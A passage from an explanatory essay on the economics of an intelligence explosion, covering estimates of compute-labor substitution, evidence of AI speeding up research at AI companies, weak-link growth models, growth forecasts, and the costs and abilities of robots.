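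When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But in that case, a team of people that never grew could set off an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Growth can still speed up temporarily when σ is below 1. Labor's share of research spending measures how strongly research effort responds to extra labor, so growth speeds up as long as p times that share is greater than β. With σ below 1, the share falls as AI researchers multiply, so growth eventually slows. The next table assumes that AI does all the thinking, labor's share starts at half, and p = 1 and β = 0.25, as before.

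| σ | Improvement in algorithms before growth slows | Peak growth rate relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | 5-fold | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | about 20,000-fold | 3.2 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

These values of p and β favor an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of p/β for software, and the central ones range from about 0.8 to 4. The ratio used here is 4. Even so, the acceleration would be barely noticeable at a σ of 0.5. At a σ of 0.9, it would be hard to tell from a real explosion while it was happening.

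### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They inferred it from how much the ratio of computing power to staff changed as pay rose relative to the price of computing power. If computing power became ten times cheaper relative to pay, the ratio would rise about 3-fold at a σ of 0.5 and 380-fold at a σ of 2.58.

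The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes computing power and labor strong substitutes. But as companies train larger models, they may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the physical input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. That estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

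The two versions give different results because the prices of their physical inputs moved in opposite directions, while labor's share of spending fell in both. In one, the input is raw computing power. It became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when an input is a good substitute for labor. In the other, the input is experiments at the size of the largest models, which became more expensive because those models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. If computing power becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest model needs 1,000 times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs 100 times more. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on an input as its price rises probably find it hard to replace.

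The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjusted that number. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the equation, so the second version's close fit (an R² of 0.98) is not good evidence for it.

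*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Only changes in the ratio affect the estimate of σ, so using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

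The first result is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onward lowers it to 1.49, and calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89, below the dividing line. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every variation. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### Small experiments and large ones

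A good researcher can save computing power by choosing experiments well and testing ideas on small models first. If results from models a thousandth of the full size are reliable, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their second version and show that it does not matter as long as it stays constant. But if AI systems learned to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests, they would in effect be increasing the supply of the scarce input. If the multiplier rose in proportion to algorithm quality, research effort would too, even at a σ of zero.

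Laboratories can also waste less of their computing power, as Amazon did when it stopped its agents from reserving chips they were not using. Such gains run out once the chips are fully used.

However, some ideas work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Better algorithms made pretraining about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Over five years, efficiency would grow nearly 100-fold for the largest models and less than 8-fold for small ones. A team that tested only small models would therefore have seen little of the benefit.

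More efficient algorithms let an experiment achieve more with the same chips, but they do the same for the final model, so they do not automatically increase the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run.

### More code, more experiments and faster progress

AI companies now publish some evidence about how much AI speeds up their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than 4 times.

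There are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR later examined Anthropic's non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The news agency AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

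| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | 2024 |
| Staff estimates of their own output | 4 times | working without AI |
| Pace of AI development | about 2 times | a year earlier |

The numbers are smaller for measures closer to actual progress, as one would expect if research is limited by something other than coding. But the comparisons have different starting points, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

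The eightfold increase in code is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. Thomas Kwa points out that if research needed a fixed amount of other work for each piece of code, faster coding could increase the amount of code only up to a limit. If coding took half of an engineer's time, the amount of code could at most double, even if AI made coding instant. Either AI sped up the other work too, or engineers are now merging a lot of code they once would not have thought worth writing. Anthropic describes both engineers doing long-deferred cleanup and human code review becoming a new bottleneck.

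Estimates differ on how much overall progress speeds up when coding and analysis get faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold. The article's author is very skeptical of this estimate and guesses that speeding up labor about 5-fold would be enough.

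This is largely a disagreement about σ. Suppose labor and computing power each get half of research spending, and progress is proportional to research effort. With computing power fixed, the Anthropic estimate implies a σ of about 0.5, and the other guess implies a σ of about 0.75. The ceiling on research speed would be about 2 times the starting level in the first case and 8 times in the second.

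OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest and says computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

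An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and over the following week the computing power allocated to experiments on them fell by 59 percent. Researchers used about 85 percent of the freed computing power for other experiments. They evidently had more experiments to run than their chips could handle, though it is unclear from this episode how well better thinking could substitute for the missing chips.

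A laboratory could measure that directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and experimental computing, and using AI labor to make the test cheaper. A laboratory could also multiply AI labor 100-fold, which would distinguish a low σ from a high one far more clearly than doubling it could.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues also do not need to know σ, because they ask how much each improvement in AI now adds to research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. By their rough estimate, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If no other inputs grow, each point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent for progress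 to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is at most about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain is right, the gain averages 9 percent a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain over those 16 points. However, AI became much more useful to researchers during this period, so the latest models may add more per point than the 9 percent average.

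They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the process, but progress then stalls because those parts are near their limits or the other parts hold it back.

Tadepalli distinguishes AI's capability, the share of AI research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because gains in capability alone spread the same computing power over more tasks, and people remain the bottleneck if only efficiency improves.

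Tadepalli estimates the returns to research on capability and on efficiency, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95 percent intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

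An explosion is possible in Tadepalli's model, even though the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research tasks is 0.61, because AI keeps taking over the tasks that hold research back. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the bottleneck is experiments, which AI cannot take over in the same way. Tadepalli leaves out experimental computing, so we cannot tell from his results whether a shortage of it would stop an explosion.

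Time is another physical input. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly toward zero. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when that time cannot fall further, and says capability may then level off, possibly many orders of magnitude above its starting level.

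Suppose the first generation of AI systems takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 24 months, so an unlimited number of generations would arrive within two years. But if building and testing a generation always takes at least a month, only five would arrive in that time, followed by twelve a year. Even then, if each generation were twice as capable as the last, capability would grow about 4,000-fold a year until some other limit stopped it.

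## Growth of the whole economy when some tasks lag

Most of the economy has little to do with AI research, and technology improves some of its tasks far faster than others. The economist William Baumol described the effect of this uneven progress, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. His best-known example was live music. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same half hour as when the composer wrote it, while a factory now makes a shirt in a fraction of the time it once took. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with other people's, or they would find other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with shirts.

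The cost disease can also slow growth. Suppose a shirt and a haircut each take an hour of work, and people always buy one of each. Shirtmakers become 5 percent more productive every year, and barbers never improve.

| Years | Hours per shirt | Hours per haircut | Pairs produced in 100 hours | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 2.5% |
| 14 | 0.51 | 1 | 66 | 1.7% |
| 28 | 0.26 | 1 | 80 | 1.0% |
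| 56 | 0.07 | 1 | 94 | 0.3% |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0% |

At the start, half of all work goes into making shirts, so a 5 percent improvement in shirt-making raises total output by 2.5 percent. After 56 years, shirts take only 6 percent of the work, and the same improvement adds 0.3 percent. As with the pile of books, output can at most double, even though nobody has run short of machines or materials.

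Later economists applied the same logic to the steps of making a single product. In 1993 Michael Kremer based a theory of economic development on the example of the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007), Charles Jones used similar reasoning to help explain why income per person in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest.

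American growth has not faded as it does in the table. Aghion and colleagues suggest a reason, which is that machines keep taking over the lagging tasks. If they take over half of the tasks that people still do, the same workers can do twice as much of each remaining task. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and nothing else improves, growth eventually settles at:

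growth of output per worker = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ)

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of about 2.4 percent. In the chapter's example, capital ends up with about a third of income and workers keep the rest, even though the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero. Weak links therefore make growth depend on how fast machines take over the lagging tasks, but they need not cap output.

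### Judgment as the lagging task

Charles Jones of Stanford wrote that chapter with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, whose model of a laboratory appeared in an earlier section. In his 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he observes that people still decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test, however fast computers calculate.

The weak-link account differs from intelligence saturation in two ways. Kording and Marinescu hold physical inputs fixed and let intelligence grow. In the weak-link account, the lagging tasks are whichever ones people still do, which may be physical, like rewiring an old house, or almost entirely mental, like negotiating a business deal. Physical capital can also grow. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, described below, assume the economy invests a fifth of its output every year.

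Suppose a hospital buys AI that reads scans instantly, but still treats hardly any more patients. A more capable AI that doctors trusted could shorten the wait if patients are waiting for a doctor to decide on their treatment, but not if they are waiting for beds. The weak-link account covers both cases, but only the shortage of beds is an example of saturation. Evidence that some tasks hold back the economy therefore supports saturation only if a shortage of physical inputs limits those tasks.

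Weak links can also raise the demand for people. Charles Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. They do many tasks besides reading scans, and cheaper reading can make those other tasks more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a driverless car takes over the whole job.

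### Computers and the 2 percent trend

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the internet. An ordinary desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the productivity of the people who use them has not risen in proportion.

Computers' small share of income helps to explain why. As the mathematics section showed, an input's income share determines how much output rises as the input grows. An input that earns 4 percent of income and grows by 25 percent a year therefore adds about one percentage point to annual growth, which is close to the most that computers have added. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000) estimated that the use of computers, software and communications equipment added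 about 1.1 points a year from 1996 to 1999, roughly double its contribution in the early 1990s. This estimate excludes efficiency gains in making the equipment.

Computers could have added more to the economy each year only if their share of income had held steady as their quantity grew, but that share has fallen since 2000.

The steady 2 percent trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without computers. Growth might have slowed without them, since ideas get harder to find. Charles Jones suggests that each great invention may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent, and that AI may be the next one. If so, AI could matter a great deal even if the growth rate never rises.

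### What machines have added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so switching itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterward because the machine keeps improving, while the person improves very little.

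Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. Jones and Tonetti split its growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's income share × (machines' productivity growth − people's productivity growth)

The baseline combines people's improvement at each task with gains from other sources, such as better products. For American private business since 1950, the estimates are:

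1.2 percent ≈ −0.1 percent + 0.35 × 3.6 percent

Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If wages and machine prices stayed the same, a machine that matched a person's cost when it took over a task would do that task for about half the person's cost 20 years later.

They also estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over a task that people still did in 1950. This suggests that improving AI at the tasks it already does will add much less to growth than giving it new ones.

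These estimates depend heavily on how quickly tasks passed from people to machines, and there are no official statistics on this. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". ChatGPT estimated that machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

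| Assumption | Machines' lead over people (points a year, at least) | Productivity growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (baseline) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | not reported |

A loss of 134 percent would mean productivity fell. If ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the measured lead of machines over people almost disappears. The figures are lower bounds, so the true lead could still be large, but the method would no longer show it. Jones and Tonetti have already changed their headline estimate of the lead once, from at least 5 points in February 2026 to at least 3 by late March across the industries they studied.

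### Infinite software

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Charles Jones asks how much richer the country would be if software became infinitely productive, and answers about 2 percent. The calculation uses the ceiling formula from the mathematics section, with everything except software as the fixed input:

new output ÷ present output = (1 ÷ 0.98)^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by 2 percent. The next table shows how this result changes with σ. Its last two columns show the effect of making tasks worth 1 percent of GDP ten times more or less productive.

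| σ | Gain from infinite software | Output if half the economy became infinitely productive | Tasks worth 1% improve tenfold | Tasks worth 1% worsen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.19 times | +0.3% | −68% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.35 times | +0.4% | −39% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2 times | +0.9% | −8% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 512 times | +2.1% | −3% |

These ceilings are calculated from present uses, so they will be too low if better software takes over new tasks. The published version of Charles Jones's essay includes a larger case, in which cognitive labor makes up half of the economy's inputs. Replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) on Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. That matches a σ of 0.2 in the table.

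When σ is low, a decline in some tasks also reduces output far more than a similar improvement raises it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites two figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper that match the last two columns at a σ of 0.2. A tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent, while a tenfold decline cuts it by 68 percent "on impact", before anyone has time to adjust.

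Neely gives two real examples from November 2026. A new router at one radio facility in Arkansas flooded the American aviation network with data and stopped flights across the country. Days later, Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed, delaying more than 1,000 flights. Delta's crews kept some planes moving by doing the work manually, so a fallback can limit the damage. Charles Jones similarly concludes that one person who misuses AI to disable a critical system could cause harm long before most of AI's benefits arrive.

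### Simulating the next few decades

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. People improve at each task by 0.5 percent a year, and the population grows by 1 percent a year. Ideas get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy.

In one scenario, the pattern of American private business since 1950 continues. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Charles Jones calls the second scenario "Moore's Law everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The results have changed as the paper has developed.

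| Version (2026) | Income above trend in 2060 if the past continues | Growth in 2040 with Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| February | 19% | no such scenario |
| March | 13% | 9.6% |
| May | 15% | 13.0% |

In the fast scenario from May, growth is 7.3 percent in 2030, and income in 2040 is 3.2 times what the old trend would have produced. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still have to do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must fail before then, perhaps because of the physical limits it omits. The fast scenario also begins with growth of 4.7 percent in 2020, but actual growth was still around 2 percent in September 2026.

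In the March version of the slow scenario, growth would eventually approach 19 percent a year, but so gradually that it reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. This version uses a value of 3 for β, the exponent from the section on research for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were below about 2.85, growth would have no upper limit in the long run, and Bloom and colleagues' estimate is not precise enough to distinguish between the two values. The difference would hardly affect growth over the next few decades.

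The latest version of *Past Automation and Future AI* came out in November 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. By July, Jones and Tonetti had lowered σ from 0.3 to 0.2, which makes weak links a tighter constraint.

### How fast tasks could be automated

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The February simulations put income only 4 percent above trend in 2040, and Coey thinks they leave out several ways AI could speed up growth. Firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, but in the model new ideas improve all machines. Better AI also speeds up AI research in the model only by raising total output. Coey also suggests counting AI agents as digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population.

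The late March version partly addresses this by adding the fast scenario, but it keeps the structure Coey criticized. Digital workers may change the results less than Coey hopes, because the model already lets machines completely replace people at any task that machines can do more cheaply. Digital workers would matter most if their supply grew much faster than that of other machines and they could do the lagging tasks. Coey acknowledges that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

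In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), Peter McCluskey expects faster automation than Jones and Tonetti do. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fast scenario. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that may stay with people for decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and robots to match a typical worker at general labor around the same time. He adds that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

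The steady-growth formula shows roughly what his forecast requires. With σ at 0.2 and people improving by 0.5 percent a year, growth of 30 percent would need machines to take over about 24 percent of the remaining tasks every year, compared with a historical rate of about 2 percent. Machines would take over half of the remaining tasks every three years instead of every 35 to 40, and firms would have to build machines fast enough to do them.

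AI's rapid progress at software makes such a change conceivable for work on computers. McCluskey extends the trend to physical tasks, for which he has less evidence. Charles Jones uses driverless cars as a warning. They completed a desert race organized by the American defense research agency DARPA in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most driving. But AI was weak for most of that time, so the history of driverless cars may exaggerate how long the next physical task will take to automate.

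McCluskey thinks weak links will remain after 2030, but that the main ones will be things like energy supply instead of human labor. If he is right, automation would make the weak-link problem much more like intelligence saturation, with physical inputs as the limit.

### Forecasts of double-digit growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ greatly. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that AI insiders and economists still disagree even when they have incentives to agree, and suggests that the disagreement may come more from their starting beliefs than from their views of AI.

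The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They advise readers to imagine how rich the economy would be after 15 years before choosing a growth rate. The table does this for their baseline and the forecasts they dispute, assuming each rate lasts 15 years.

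| Source of the figure | Growth per year | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | about 2 times |
| Dario Amodei | 10–15% | 4–8 times |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | 30% | 51 times |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 100% | 32,768 times |

The highest growth forecasts look absurd when compounded over many years, but their supporters may expect only a short burst. An economy that doubled every year for three years would be eight times as large, which is extraordinary but easier to imagine.

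Moll and Imas grant that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. When machines replace labor, a shortage of workers no longer limits output, and each new machine can help produce more machines. But they argue that this would happen soon only if automation spread quickly through the whole economy, AI dramatically sped up research, firms invested, customers bought what the firms made, and AI-driven cyberattacks did not destroy much of the gain.

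The condition closest to Baumol's argument is that people keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce. If they instead spend the money they save on human company, land or other things that machines cannot make more plentiful, the fast-growing part of the economy shrinks as a share of the total, as shirts did in the first table. This seems a strong reason to doubt that rapid progress at computer work alone would produce double-digit growth for long. The reason is weaker if robots can do most physical work and customers don't mind robots doing it.

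Even economists who study weak links allow for much faster growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030. In the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the substantial one, it raises GDP by 8 percent by 2030 and reduces cognitive employment by 4 percent. In the extreme one, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

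The Jones among them is Charles Jones. According to a disclosure in 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his essay, he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026, and the company approached him after he had finished the essay. The extreme scenario is consistent with his weak-link argument, because machines taking over many tasks at once could raise output quickly for a few years, after which growth would depend on how soon they took over the rest.

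Moll has also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Moll could still win the bet if growth reached 12 percent in one year, but that would be evidence against the essay's forecast.

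## When physical inputs can grow or be replaced

The ceiling on output is a multiple of the physical input, so it rises when the physical input grows. If σ is below 1 and intelligence is already abundant, output stays close to the ceiling, and:

growth of output ≈ growth of the physical input

Kording and Marinescu cite average growth in American capital input of 3.4 percent a year, which doubles it about every 21 years. The table compares a physical input that grows at that rate with one that is fixed and one that doubles every two years. It assumes that AI doubles every six months, σ is 0.6 and the physical input earns half of income today.

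| Physical input | Output after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grows 3.4% a year | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 15 | 90 | 2,900 |

In the middle row, AI multiplies output by about 2.8, mostly within five years. After that, output grows by 3.4 percent a year however fast AI improves. In the bottom row, output grows 90-fold in a decade, even though extra intelligence is just as useless by the end as it is in the middle row. So saturation is compatible with explosive growth, as long as the physical input can grow explosively too.

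Extra machines alone are not enough, because physical work also needs people, and Kording and Marinescu treat the two as complements. The American population grows by less than 1 percent a year. If machines multiplied much faster than workers, the shortage of workers would eventually slow growth to the pace of the workforce plus whatever technical progress added. Robots capable of doing the workers' jobs would remove that limit, because factories could build more of them.

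### Robot bodies and robot control

A robot needs a body that can do the job and a controller that can direct it. If the body is the limit, better AI will help little until engineers build better bodies, but if control is the limit, better AI could quickly add to the supply of physical labor. Having a person operate the robot remotely can help show which one is the limit. If the person succeeds at a task that the robot's own software cannot do, the body is good enough for that task.

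Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that hardware is not the bottleneck in robotics. Binder points out that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. In a more recent example, Tesla's humanoid robots tended bar in 2024, apparently under the control of human operators, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*.

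Recent experiments support him in part. Li, Chen and colleagues tested tasks such as turning a block within one hand and using a hammer in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026). When software simply copied the operator's finger positions onto a five-fingered robot hand, the hand turned the block in 27 percent of attempts and always failed the hammer task. They then trained a controller that took the operator's intended positions for the fingertips and the object and computed how to push and grip. With this controller, the same hand succeeded in 80 percent of attempts with the block and 67 percent with the hammer. So even a failure under remote control does not prove that the robot's body is inadequate.

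In the user study reported in *SAPS* (2026), 13 people shared control of a real robot with its software, and together they succeeded more often than either did alone. Software can also come close to human operators on its own. In *Teleopit* (2026), operators had a humanoid robot put a bottle in a box and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Two AI systems trained on those recordings succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts without an operator.

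Tasks with the same success rate can still take very different amounts of time. In the tests for *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people took 7 seconds to pick up a pen with their own hands and 31 seconds through robot arms, and they succeeded in all 40 attempts either way. The human brain was the same in both cases, so the extra time came from the robot arms, the senses the operator lost or the control equipment.

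A limited sense of touch may account for some of what robots can't do. *The Missing Touch* (2026) describes robots that learned to roll a peg from human demonstrations. A robot that learned from operators who could feel the shape of the contact needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, while one that learned from operators without that feedback needed 19. That is too few attempts to establish a difference in reliability, but the first robot was clearly faster. Better sensing equipment had produced better control, so the limits set by equipment and by control are hard to separate completely. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even ideal software could not make today's robots do everything people can.

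*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) surveyed what robots could do without human control as of February. Warehouse robots picked up and moved thousands of kinds of objects with more than 99 percent reliability. A humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent, at about a quarter of human speed. No robot had assembled flat-pack furniture or cooked a pasta dish. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be coping with unfamiliar objects and places, which is largely a problem of control. They also mention that the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, a limit that no software can remove.

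Poor control now keeps robots from doing many tasks at all, while their bodies limit how fast and how long they can work. Better AI could add a lot of physical labor with existing robot designs, but a robot with a human-level mind would not automatically match a human worker.

### What robots cost and how many there are

Kording and Marinescu assume that people will keep most physical work, partly because robots are getting cheaper only slowly. They report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, in 2015 dollars. That is about 5 percent a year, whereas the price of computing halves every two years. Their source dates from 2021, so the 2025 price was a forecast.

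Figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) suggest the forecast was roughly right. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the robots installed in a year at $16.7 billion, and its *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) puts the number installed in 2024 at 542,000. If both figures cover the same year, the average robot cost about $31,000, or roughly $23,000 in 2015 dollars.

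But the price of a robot arm is only part of the cost of automating a job. Binder points out that conventional industrial robots can neither see nor think, so engineers have to program every motion in advance at great expense. AI could make a working robot much cheaper even if the arm's price hardly changed.

Prices may also fall faster if production speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that solar panels became about 20 percent cheaper with every doubling of the total ever installed. If the same were true of robots, and the total ever made grew by 9 percent a year, a 20 percent price cut would take eight years. If the total quadrupled in a year, as it can with a new product, prices would fall by 36 percent in that year. A slow past decline in the price of a mature product is therefore weak evidence of how fast prices would fall in a production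 boom. Nobody knows yet whether the price of humanoid robots will follow the same pattern as that of solar panels.

Some robots would already be cheap enough to compete with people if they could do the work. Rivière and Denain list Unitree's G1 humanoid at $13,500, 1X's Neo at $20,000 and Figure's humanoid at $130,000. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would do $150 worth of work a day. At that rate, a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in 200 days and the Figure robot in about two years and five months, not counting repairs, electricity and supervision. Robots' limited abilities seem to be a bigger obstacle than their price, which weakens Kording and Marinescu's case that physical work will stay with people.

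Humanoid robot production is growing quickly from a low base. The research firm IDC estimates that nearly 25,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites global estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put the Chinese companies' total above 40,000.

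Even the highest count is small compared with the number of conventional robots already in use. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the number in use rose by 9 percent to 5 million. The IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 percent a year. This ordinary industry sales forecast does not include explosive growth before 2030.

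### Factories that build factories

Today, a company that doubles its machines also needs more people to run them. Once AI and robots can do nearly all industrial work, the argument goes, robots could mine the ore, make the parts and assemble more robots, factories and power plants, so the whole industrial system could copy itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion.

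They illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose automated factories could double their number every two years at full capacity, but they spend a quarter of that capacity on other goods. Their number then grows by 75 percent every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

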